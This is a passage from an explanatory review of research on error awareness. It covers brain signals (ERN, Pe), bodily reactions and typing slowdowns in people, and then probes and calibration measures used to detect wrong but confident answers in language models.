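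People may also use error information for something besides reporting. Desender and colleagues describe an experiment in which a larger Pe after one trial predicted a higher boundary on the next, meaning that people waited for more evidence before responding. This suggests that doubt about one response makes people more careful with the next, but the result is a correlation. Something else, such as a general rise in attention to accuracy, could cause both the larger Pe and the higher boundary.

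### Reported errors without an ERN

If the Pe can draw on several kinds of evidence, people should be able to detect some errors without the early signal, the ERN. Dumsky and colleagues tested this with a flanker task in which a mask sometimes hid the target completely. The ERN should disappear when the target is hidden, because it depends on the brain having the correct response available.

People could still know that pressing the flankers' key was an error, because the researchers had told them so. Pressing either of the other two keys was a guess with a 50% chance of being right.

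Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser had used this design in 2018 and found a Pe without an ERN after flanker errors with a hidden target. They did not ask people to report their errors, whereas Dumsky and colleagues asked for a report after every response.

Of the 33 participants, 21 detected these errors well. They reported 81.6% of their flanker errors when the target was hidden, close to the 84.0% they reported when it was visible. After guesses, when they could not know whether they were right, they answered "don't know" 93% of the time and "error" only 3%.

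The brain signal analysis included only the flanker errors that people reported and the guesses they were unsure about. No response to a hidden target can count as correct, so the researchers used correct responses from the condition with the shorter visible target (133 ms) as a baseline.

| Hidden target, compared with correct responses at 133 ms | ERN | Pe |
|---|---|---|
| Reported flanker errors | −0.08 microvolts (p = .749) | 2.43 microvolts (p < .001) |
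| Guesses rated "don't know" | −0.07 microvolts (p = .814) | 1.54 microvolts (p < .001) |

The reported errors had no measurable ERN but a clear Pe. Dumsky and colleagues conclude that people can become aware of an error without an ERN and that the two signals come from independent systems. They suggest that the Pe was smaller after guesses because a guess had only a 50% chance of being wrong, while a flanker error was certainly wrong.

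Whether the ERN appears to be missing in reported flanker errors depends partly on the baseline. Compared with correct responses to targets shown for 250 ms, these errors had a more negative wave (−0.55 microvolts, p = .011). But guesses differed from that baseline by almost the same amount (−0.53 microvolts), so the difference more likely comes from the baseline, which also differed somewhat from the correct responses at 133 ms. Comparing flanker errors directly with guesses avoids this problem because the target was hidden in both cases. Their early waves were nearly identical (p = .923).

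The data are consistent with a small ERN. Given the variation between people, the true value behind the measured −0.08 microvolts could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.4. That range excludes the average of −1.75 microvolts found after errors with a 250 ms target, but includes the −0.55 microvolts found after errors with a 133 ms target. In a separate comparison of flanker errors alone, the ERN was not reliably smaller with a hidden target than with a 133 ms one (p = .214).

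The claim that the ERN and the Pe come from separate systems also depends on the two signals responding differently when the target is hidden. The ERN varied across the three conditions and the Pe did not, but the direct test of whether the two patterns differed narrowly missed significance (p = .054). The 2018 experiment had already found the same dissociation, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single study.

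Dumsky and colleagues left the other 12 participants out of these analyses because those participants reported less than 40% of their flanker errors when the target was hidden. When the target was visible, they detected errors about as well as the others. They may have relied on knowing the correct response, and therefore perhaps on the ERN, without using the rule about the flankers. So the main result describes what about two thirds of the participants could do, and may not describe how most people usually notice errors.

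People also detected these errors in an unusual way. They could use an explicit rule to work out that they were wrong, just as someone who enters four digits into a lock that takes five knows the code can't be right. The result shows that people can be aware of an error without an ERN, but it leaves open whether the ERN contributes when they know the correct response. *Early correlates of error-related brain activity predict subjective timing of error awareness* reports that early brain activity after an error predicts when people feel they became aware of it. The two results are compatible if the ERN is one of several sources of evidence.

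### Damage to the cingulate cortex

Hiding the target removes the ERN, the early signal, because people can't tell which response is correct. Brain damage can affect this signal even when people have all the information they need. Maier and colleagues' 2015 study, in which Italian speakers judged each response aloud, examined people with damage to the rostral (forward) part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Their rapid error monitoring was impaired, but their error signalling was intact. Dumsky and colleagues cite the study as support for the view that the two rely on independent systems.

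This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an artificial rule about flankers. But an impaired early signal may still carry enough information for a person to report an error, especially when the experimenter asks after every response. People may also learn to compensate after an injury by paying more attention to how their movements look and feel. The finding therefore shows that people can report errors despite a weakened early process, but it doesn't show that the process normally plays no part in reporting.

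### A Pe without a report

None of these experiments shows that the Pe registers errors that people would confidently deny. Some did find a Pe after unreported errors, including the original eye-movement study, which found a small one. But *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness Revealed* (Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois, 2011) found none in a go/no-go task with 14 people.

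The strict payoffs in the brightness task give a clearer example. The late signal averaged 2.46 microvolts across all errors and 4.64 across the 43.3% that people reported, which leaves roughly 0.8 microvolts for the unreported ones. This estimate ignores differences between participants and between the baselines. But people reported 82.1% of their errors under the lenient payoffs. If the evidence was similar in both conditions, lenient payoffs would have led people to report about two thirds of these unreported errors. People probably suspected many of these errors but didn't report them because false reports carried a large penalty.

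The guesses in the hidden-target task also produced a Pe without an error report. People could answer "don't know" about these guesses and nearly always did. A yes-or-no question would have hidden this doubt, so the same Pe could have looked like an error signal without awareness.

To show that the Pe carries information about errors beyond what people can report, researchers would need to run the same test as for the ERN, comparing errors with correct responses when people had rated both as certainly correct. The confidence scale would again need many steps, because Boldt and Yeung found that the error-related activity varied with small differences in confidence near the top of the scale.

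## Pupil, heart, skin and typing speed after errors

Errors also affect the pupils, the heart and the sweat glands. People don't control these reactions deliberately and rarely notice them, so a reaction after an unreported error could show that the nervous system had detected the error. But these reactions are slower than the brain signals, and many things besides errors cause them.

### From the brain to the body

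*Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* (Harsay, Spaan and colleagues, 2012) describes a path that all three reactions may share. The anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the insula connect to cell clusters in the brainstem that regulate arousal. One of these, the locus coeruleus, produces most of the brain's noradrenaline, a chemical that increases alertness. The brainstem acts on the body through the autonomic nervous system, whose sympathetic nerves prepare the body for action and whose parasympathetic nerves mostly calm it.

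| Measure | How the brain changes it | Typical delay | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil width | Sympathetic nerves widen the pupil, and the brain inhibits the parasympathetic nerves that narrow it | Peaks after 1 to 2 seconds | Light, effort, surprise, general arousal |
| Heart rate | The vagus nerve, which is parasympathetic, slows the heart | One or two heartbeats | Breathing, movement, surprise |
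| Skin conductance | Sympathetic nerves activate sweat glands, and sweat conducts electricity | Starts after 0.5 to 4.5 seconds | Novelty, emotion, effort, temperature |

All three reactions belong to the orienting response, a reflex-like reaction to unexpected events that might matter. According to Wessel and colleagues, researchers proposed as early as 1971 that the heart slows after errors as part of this response. Errors are usually rare, so a bodily reaction to an error may be a reaction to surprise. *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome* reports that pupils widened more when people learned they were wrong than when they learned they were right, and that this difference was larger when they had been sure of their answer.

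Differences in difficulty could also explain why pupils widen more on errors. In a Stroop task, people name the colour of a word that may spell out a different colour. *A closer look at cognitive control* found that when the word and colour conflicted, pupils widened about twice as much on errors as on correct responses (0.298 against 0.142). Some of these trials may have been harder than others, and the extra effort could have widened the pupils whether or not people registered their errors.

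The difference can appear before the response. In *Pupillometry Tracks Errors in Interval Timing*, people judged whether brief intervals were long or short, and their pupils were wider on error trials while the stimulus was still present. A reaction to an error can't start before the error, so part of this difference must have another cause, such as the person's arousal.

### Heart rate and pupils after wrong eye movements

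Wessel and colleagues measured heart rate and pupil width in the first of their two eye-movement experiments. Trials lasted about six to seven seconds, long enough for slow bodily reactions to develop. The researchers calculated heart rate from the time between beats and compared it with the rate in the half second before the eye movement.

Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the eye movement, the heart slowed more after reported errors than after correct movements (t = 3.12, p < .05). After unreported errors, it slowed slightly less than after correct movements, but this difference was not reliable. The paper gives t = 1.27 and p = .052 for it, but with 17 people that t value corresponds to a p-value of about .22. With either p-value, the paper found extra slowing only after reported errors.

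The pupils were harder to measure because people looked towards a white circle when they made an error and away from it when they were correct, so light from the circle could narrow the pupils more on errors. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how pupil width at each moment depended on the timing and size of the eye movement, then subtracted this estimate. They did this separately for errors and correct movements.

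After this correction, the pupils were wider on reported than on unreported errors during several periods, including one from 200 to 300 ms after the circle appeared and others from 1,640 ms onwards. The early difference can hardly be a reaction to the error, because people made their errors about 190 ms after the circle appeared and the pupil takes at least about 200 ms to react to anything. A more plausible explanation is a difference in arousal before the error. The later differences came after the screen asked people, at 1,500 ms, to judge their response, so they could partly reflect the judgement.

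Pupil width therefore also followed the report, but this experiment can't show whether unreported errors widen the pupil at all, partly because of the correction. If the estimates included a constant term, as they usually do, subtracting them would give errors and correct movements the same average pupil width. Reported errors could then be above that average only if unreported errors were below it, so comparing unreported errors with correct movements would tell us little.

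### Skin conductance after wrong key presses

O'Connell and colleagues recorded skin conductance from two fingers during their go/no-go task with colour words. They measured the largest rise between 0.5 and 4.5 seconds after each no-go word, which people were not supposed to respond to.

| Response to a no-go word | Average rise in skin conductance |
|---|---|
| Reported error | 0.243 microsiemens |
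| Unreported error | 0.080 microsiemens |
| Correctly held back | 0.203 microsiemens |

Skin conductance rose reliably less after unreported errors than after reported errors or correct responses, which did not differ reliably from each other (p = .17). When people reported an error or responded correctly, they had probably noticed that the word was one of the rare ones that required them to hold back. If they missed this, they would have had no reason to report an error and nothing surprising to react to.

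The researchers describe the skin response as absent after unreported errors. The average of 0.080 is consistent with this, because it measures the largest rise in each recording, and noise nearly always puts that above zero. Detecting a weak response would have required comparing unreported errors with ordinary correct key presses, but the researchers gave skin results only for no-go words. The evidence therefore shows that the skin response occurs mainly when people notice their errors, with no sign of a separate response to unreported errors.

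The act of reporting could also have raised skin conductance, because the report came 1.5 seconds later, well within the measurement period. But reporting can't be the whole explanation, because skin conductance rose almost as much when people correctly held back and had nothing to report.

### Pupils and awareness in later studies

Later work also links the pupil to awareness. Harsay, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Error blindness and motivational significance*, found that shifts in brain networks centred on the anterior insula varied with both error awareness and pupil dilation. Lenzoni, Horngacher and colleagues, in *Pupil dilation as a physiological marker of metacognitive processes*, treat the pupil as a marker of how people judge their own performance, including their confidence and awareness of errors.

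Research on sounds also supports a link between pupil widening and awareness. In one experiment in *Conscious processing of auditory regularities induces a pupil dilation*, 38 people listened to sequences of sounds with an overall pattern that was occasionally broken. Afterwards, 22 of them showed that they had noticed the pattern. When the pattern broke, pupils widened only in this group.

But pupils can also widen when people are unaware of what they did, so widening is not sufficient evidence of awareness. In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, people made moves in a puzzle, then the board disappeared and a quiz sometimes followed. Their pupils widened by similar amounts after moves they were aware of and moves they were not, peaking at about 1.3 seconds. Their blinking increased more after moves they were aware of. These moves were not necessarily errors, so the result doesn't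 show that pupils respond to unreported errors.

The closest case to an unreported error comes from research on choice blindness, in which people choose between options and the experimenter then secretly presents a different option as the one they chose. Many people do not mention the switch and even explain why they made a choice they never made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that people's pupils widened on switched trials even when they did not report the switch at the time. The effect came mainly from trials on which they reported the switch later.

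If the experimenters had asked only once, these trials would have looked like detection without awareness. The later reports suggest that people had often noticed something but not reported it. The same may be true when a bodily reaction follows an unreported error.

### The anterior insula and the direction of cause

People might notice an error and then react physically, or the physical reaction might help them notice the error. The second possibility has led researchers to focus on the anterior insula, the front part of a brain region that receives information about the state of the body. *Error awareness and the insula* proposes that this area combines signals from inside the body with sensory information. If so, a change in heartbeat could add to the evidence of an error. *An aware error is a salient event* similarly proposes that the anterior insula uses bodily signals to mark errors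 as important.

Brain imaging links the anterior insula both to reported errors and to events that involve no error. Harsay and colleagues (2012) scanned 14 people during an eye-movement task and a task in which they pressed a button whenever a rare X appeared among many Os. Reported errors and Xs that appeared after a long wait activated some of the same areas, including the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the brainstem. Detecting a rare X involves no error, so activity in these areas may reflect how important an event is. A finer analysis suggested that errors and rare Xs might activate different groups of cells within the anterior insula.

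The insula also affects the body it monitors. *Error awareness and the insula* cites operations on people with epilepsy in which stimulating the insula changed the patients' heart rate. Insula activity during a reported error could therefore cause the bodily reaction, respond to it, or both.

Skin conductance probably changes too slowly to help people report errors quickly. People in the earlier experiments often reported errors after about 700 ms, when the skin response has barely begun, and information about it would still have to travel back to the brain. The heart could contribute sooner, because the vagus nerve can delay the next beat. The brainstem activity that widens the pupils also releases noradrenaline across the brain, which could affect awareness before the pupils visibly change and without the person feeling them widen.

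Some evidence suggests that arousal affects people's awareness of their errors. O'Connell and colleagues found that people's general level of arousal, estimated from slow and fast brain rhythms over the whole task, correlated with the share of errors they reported. More directly, *Error awareness and the insula* describes an experiment in which healthy people noticed more of their errors after taking methylphenidate, a stimulant that increases dopamine and noradrenaline, than after a placebo. But the drug also affects attention and memory, and it may have made people more willing to report errors. Neither finding shows that the bodily reaction to a particular error helps people notice it.

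A stronger test would examine people with damage to the anterior insula. If they reported fewer errors despite understanding the task, the area would probably be necessary for awareness of errors. The review cites no such study as of 2013, but it describes one of people with damage to the thalamus, a relay area deep in the brain. They reported 39% of their errors in a flanker task, compared with 85% for healthy people of similar age. That result is uncertain because patients who respond slowly may notice an error but not press the extra button to report it. To learn whether the bodily reaction causes awareness or results from it, researchers would also need to change the reaction, for example with a drug that blocks the heart's response but does not enter the brain.

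### Typists whose screens were altered

Typing speed is the clearest example of behaviour that reflects errors when reports do not. Skilled typists slow down briefly after hitting a wrong key. In Logan and Crump's (2010) *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, typists copied words that appeared one at a time, while a program secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The researchers recorded their typing speed and asked them about their accuracy.

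| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What the typist tended to report | Typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | Correct | Normal |
| Error | Error | Error | Slower |
| Error | Correct word | Correct | Slower |
| Correct word | Error | Error | Normal |

The last two rows show that typists slowed after corrected errors but not after inserted ones. If they had slowed because they believed they had made an error, the reverse would have happened. Their typing speed therefore depended on the keys they had pressed, while their reports depended mostly on the screen.

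Logan and Crump ran three experiments that differed in how they asked typists for reports. In the first, typists assessed their performance afterwards. In the second, they judged each word immediately, and they still took credit for errors the program had corrected and blame for errors it had inserted. In the third, the researchers told typists that the program might correct or insert errors. Typists then recognised inserted errors fairly well but still tended to take credit for the program's corrections. In all three experiments, typists slowed down after their own errors but not after inserted ones.

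In Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, Logan suggests that a lower-level system types and corrects mistakes, while a higher-level system assigns credit and blame. Jonathan Cohen, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, said many psychologists had suspected that the mind detects errors in several ways, but nobody had established this.

The program misled typists when they reported whether a word was right and who was responsible for it. They made these judgements with the finished word in view, and in ordinary typing the screen is a reliable guide. A typist might have felt a finger slip, seen the correct word and concluded that nothing had gone wrong. The third experiment supports this possibility, since typists could partly separate their own actions from the screen once they had a reason to distrust it. The study therefore shows that typing can reflect an error that the typist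 denies making, but it doesn't show that the typist felt nothing at the time.

The slowing may have a cause other than detecting the error. A typist who is unsure of a spelling may hit a wrong key and then hesitate over the next one, or a misplaced finger may take longer to reach the next key. Inserted errors rule out a reaction to the screen as the cause, but they can't rule out these explanations because they involve neither hesitation nor a misplaced finger.

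### Slowing after errors in other tasks

Evidence from typing suggests that people can slow down after errors they don't report, but most button-press and eye-movement experiments that found slowing found it only after reported errors. Kirschner and colleagues tested this in 63 people who judged whether numbers were above or below 55 and pressed a different button for certain targets. People noticed 58% of their errors. With difficulty and other influences accounted for, they slowed by 11.5 ms after reported errors but did not reliably slow after unreported ones. Accuracy did not reliably improve after either kind of error.

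In this task, each new trial began immediately after people judged the previous one, so pressing the "error" button could itself have slowed the next response, for example by making people more cautious. In the first eye-movement experiment by Wessel and colleagues, people also responded more slowly after reported errors (284 ms) than after unreported ones (269 ms), but neither time differed clearly from the 279 ms after correct movements.

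Dali and colleagues, however, found the opposite pattern in their large fMRI study, and *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* reports no clear effect of awareness. That paper concludes that awareness and the control of behaviour after errors may rely on partly separate mechanisms.

Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers use "slowing" to mean different things. In typing, the next key press follows within a fraction of a second, so slowing could reflect a disruption to the movement. In most laboratory tasks, the next response comes a second or more later, often after the person has judged the error, so slowing is more likely to reflect caution or surprise. Typing speed can therefore show the effect of an unreported error even if slowing on the next laboratory trial usually depends on noticing the error.

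### Replacing reports with physiology

Unlike reports, a reliable physiological measure of error awareness wouldn't interrupt the task or depend on people remembering to answer and thinking the error worth mentioning. Klein and colleagues asked whether researchers could infer error awareness from brain activity without asking people. They had the Pe in mind because Murphy's group had used it to predict, before people responded, whether they would report an error. The same question applies to the heart, pupils and skin.

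Low accuracy is one obstacle. Kirschner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from brain activity whether people would report an error. At its best, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even with a perfect classifier, testing whether a signal measures awareness would be circular, because researchers find out which errors people were aware of by asking them. A classifier trained on those answers learns to predict reports, including any bias in them. In Steinhauser and Yeung's payoff experiment, for example, a perfect classifier trained under the lenient payoffs would label nearly twice as many errors "aware" as one trained under the strict payoffs, mainly because the payoffs changed how readily people reported errors.

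The skin conductance study is an example of this circularity. O'Connell and colleagues used the weak skin response partly to confirm that people had not consciously processed their unreported errors. They relied on an earlier finding that the skin doesn't respond when people are unaware of an error. But that finding also depended on people's reports, so the skin response can't independently confirm those reports.

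Physiological signals could still help researchers decide when to question a report. If someone's pupils widen after an error they didn't report, the experimenter could ask about that trial again, as the choice-blindness study did. If the person then says they had noticed something, the first report was incomplete. If they still deny noticing anything, the pupil response alone can't show whether they were unaware of the error or unwilling to admit it.

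## Probes that detect errors behind confident answers from language models

Researchers can check a language model's answers against an answer key and train a probe to predict which ones are right, so the probe doesn't depend on the model's own reports. The probe can flag wrong answers that the model states with high confidence. But it can succeed without using any information about the answer itself, for example by detecting which questions are hard.

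### How to build a probe

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers, and every layer changes the numbers. The list has 2,048 numbers in the model studied in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). A probe reads such a list and estimates whether the answer is wrong.

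1. Researchers give the model questions with known answers and save what it writes.
2. For each answer, they record the activity $h$ at a chosen layer and token.
3. They label the answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
4. They fit a logistic regression, which turns the activity into a probability of error.
5. They test the fitted probe on questions it has not seen.

The logistic regression has this form:

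$$p(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by its own weight in $w$, adds up the results and adds the constant $b$. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$, without changing the language model, so that wrong answers get high probabilities and right answers get low ones. This usually includes a penalty on large weights.

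The probe must be tested on questions that were not in its training set. If the model answers each question four times and the answers to the same question are split between the training and test sets, the probe can score well by learning which questions the model tends to get wrong. Kirin reports that a similar overlap inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that how well a probe detects errors also depends on the choice of token. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The researchers used a language model to locate this part of each answer and trained probes on the activity there. The table gives AUROCs for one of the models they tested, Mistral-7b-instruct, on trivia questions, sentences that test for gender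 bias, and maths problems.

| Signal | Trivia | Gender bias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether the exact answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

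Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode much more about their errors than researchers had recognised. They also report that a model can encode the right answer while consistently writing a wrong one. However, their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, so the probes do not seem to detect a general signal of falsehood. The probes' advantage over token scores on the trivia questions was also smaller in another model, Llama-3-8b-instruct (0.83 against 0.79).

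### Three signals called "internal"

Papers use "internal confidence" for several different measurements. For example, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) uses the term for the average token probability of the answer and does not train a probe. The table applies three such measurements, with invented values, to the earlier example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

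| Signal | How researchers obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | Apply a trained classifier to the model's activity | 0.8 that the answer is wrong |
| Token probability | Read off the probability of the words the model wrote | 0.6 for "Sydney" |
| Agreement | Ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers | 6 of 10 answers name Sydney |

These signals can disagree. Token probability may be low because there are several good ways to word an answer. Agreement compares finished answers, so it needs no access to the model's activity, but it fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. A probe can detect wrong answers whether they vary or stay the same, but only because researchers trained it on examples of right and wrong answers.

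Ferdous asked two models of about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to identify the food in photographs by choosing among four names. One of them, Qwen2-VL, was right 87% of the time when the photographs had heavy glare. Its token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence. The comparison on clear photographs (0.92 against 0.49) rests on a single error, because the model was right on 99% of about 100 photographs. On very dark photographs, where accuracy fell to 22%, neither signal worked well (0.62 and 0.68).

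### Calibration error

Confidence is well calibrated if answers given at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

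Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 20 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.20 |

The calibration error is 0.20, and the AUROC is 0.65. Subtracting 20 points from every rating would reduce the calibration error to zero without changing the AUROC. A constant rating of 55% would also have a calibration error of zero, since 11 of the 20 answers are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a signal can detect errors.

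Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) report a similar case in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They compared three confidence signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. They measured how well each signal separates right from wrong answers using resolution, which is higher when accuracy differs more between the confidence groups.

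| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| Agreement among 10 answers | 0.068 | 0.064 |

Agreement had the worst calibration error but twice the resolution of stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy after the researchers rescaled it.

### Forecasts with the wrong numbers attached

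The clearest calibration result for a probe comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. It read a question and usually several news articles, reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer was right. It was told in the prompt that its score would depend on that estimate. The model answered each of the 302 test questions ten times, giving 3,020 answers.

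The probe summarised activity at layer 21 of 36 across the reasoning text, instead of reading a single token. Its calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was overconfident mainly at the top of the scale. Its answers were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and only 44% of the time when its stated confidence was 75%.

But the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUROCs were 0.756 and 0.758). The stated numbers were merely too high, and someone with the same training data could replace "93%" with 70% and "75%" with 44% without looking inside the model. This result shows that the model exaggerates its confidence, but it doesn't show that the model's activity contains information about errors that its stated confidence lacks.

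Sarfati and colleagues also tested two larger models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training in forecasting.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes also ranked answers better here. Some of this advantage could come from reasoning text that already contained the answer or a probability. When the researchers removed such cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had a reliable advantage of 0.110 in AUROC. GLM-4.7-Flash's probe had an advantage of 0.055, which could be due to chance.

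A test on competition maths problems was a fairer comparison, because it included stated confidence that the researchers had rescaled using known answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained to state its confidence accurately, this rescaled confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe was still better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative.

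### Models that are nearly always sure

Rescaling doesn't help when a model states the same confidence every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers, although they answered only 59–76% of the questions correctly. Two models never gave a rating below 50%. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

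A later paper by the same researcher, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), says that probes reach AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.8 on these questions and cites the trivia study, but that study did not use probes. The trivia study's main evidence for hidden information is that questions the models found harder got lower average confidence ratings across the seven models (a correlation of 0.50). This correlation uses stated confidence, so it shows that some information does reach the ratings.

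The later paper includes its own probe experiment on one model, Gemma 3 4B. The probes were trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on 1,000 new ones. The model answered 57% of the new questions correctly and gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them.

| Signal in Gemma 3 4B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
| Probe, first layer | 0.619 |
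| Probe, last layer | 0.805 |
| Probe, middle layer | 0.837 |

This is much stronger evidence of a gap between what a probe can read and what the model states than the forecasting result is. But it comes from a single model, and the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the model had only a brief instruction to state its confidence.

The same paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten answers. That signal appears to count how many of the ten answers match the answer key, not each other. A model that wrongly answered "Sydney" ten times would then score 0 out of 10, even though its answers were all the same. The AUROC shows that the model usually gets the same questions right or wrong each time, but nobody could use the signal to detect errors without already having the answers.

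### Changing how the question is asked

A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. Ghosh and colleagues gave factual questions and maths problems to five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. If each format measured the same underlying confidence, a question rated high in one should usually be rated high in the others. Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of at least 0.60 as the standard.

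| Formats compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and choice to answer or pass | −0.069 |
| Label and choice to answer or pass | 0.247 |

The choice format gave 1 point for a right answer, subtracted 2 for a wrong one and gave 0 for a pass. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points from answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which, in the number format, they had stated at least 90% confidence.

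Giving a percentage and making a decision under penalties are quite different tasks, although Ghosh and colleagues describe them as slightly different prompts. The percentage format also produced ratings of 90 or more on 87% of questions, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The results therefore show that a single way of asking can't establish what a model can report about its errors, but not how much a small change of wording would matter.

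In a more extreme case from Cacioli's trivia study, asking for one of ten confidence categories without any reasoning disrupted the answers themselves, and five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right.

Apart from the GLM models, the models described here are also small, with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Cacioli cites another group's report that a model with 27 billion parameters gave more varied confidence ratings, so near-constant ratings may partly result from small model size or very simple prompts.

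### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect the information about errors in its activity because the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. They trained two linear probes on each of three model families, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it stated.

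The weights of a linear probe form a direction in the space of possible activity. To compare two directions $w$ and $v$, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

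Directions at right angles can still carry the same information, though. If two of the numbers in $h$ always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second, the probes always agree even though their cosine similarity is 0. Values near zero are also common by chance. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016.

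Miao and Ungar partly address this by comparing a set of ten directions for each property instead of a single direction. The two sets were almost as far apart as random ones. But Miao and Ungar recorded the activity under different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating, and the difference in prompts could also have separated the directions.

Miao and Ungar got a less clear-cut result with another method. They computed one direction from the average difference in activity between high and low confidence, and another from the average difference between high and low accuracy. The similarity between the two directions was as high as +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt and as low as −0.63 under a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, but they used activity from the end of the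 prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the difference may come from the instructions.

A more direct test is to compare stated confidence with probe scores question by question. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.086 between the two. Their probe predicted whether repeated answers would disagree, not whether an answer was wrong, but the weak correlation supports the idea that models make little use of the information a probe can read when they state their confidence.

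### Hard questions or wrong answers?

A probe may detect that a question is hard without detecting anything wrong with the answer. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A probe that only distinguishes easy from hard questions would give right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, but it would still have an AUROC of 0.81, about as high as many of the results above.

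Several of these results fit this explanation. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe was trained to predict how often the model gets a question right, which is a measure of difficulty. It used activity from before the model answered, so it could not have been responding to an error in a particular answer. In the forecasting study, probes at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the probe that used the reasoning. Accuracy in that study was 86–94% when the articles mentioned the right answer and 26–33% when they did not, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the answer was in the prompt.

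The wording of a question can be enough to predict disagreement among the answers. Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question. In 9 of 11 comparisons on factual questions, it predicted this disagreement at least as well as the probe did at the first layer where the probe became useful.

Kirin tested the objection by collecting four answers to each question and comparing them. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It received facts and rules and had to say whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

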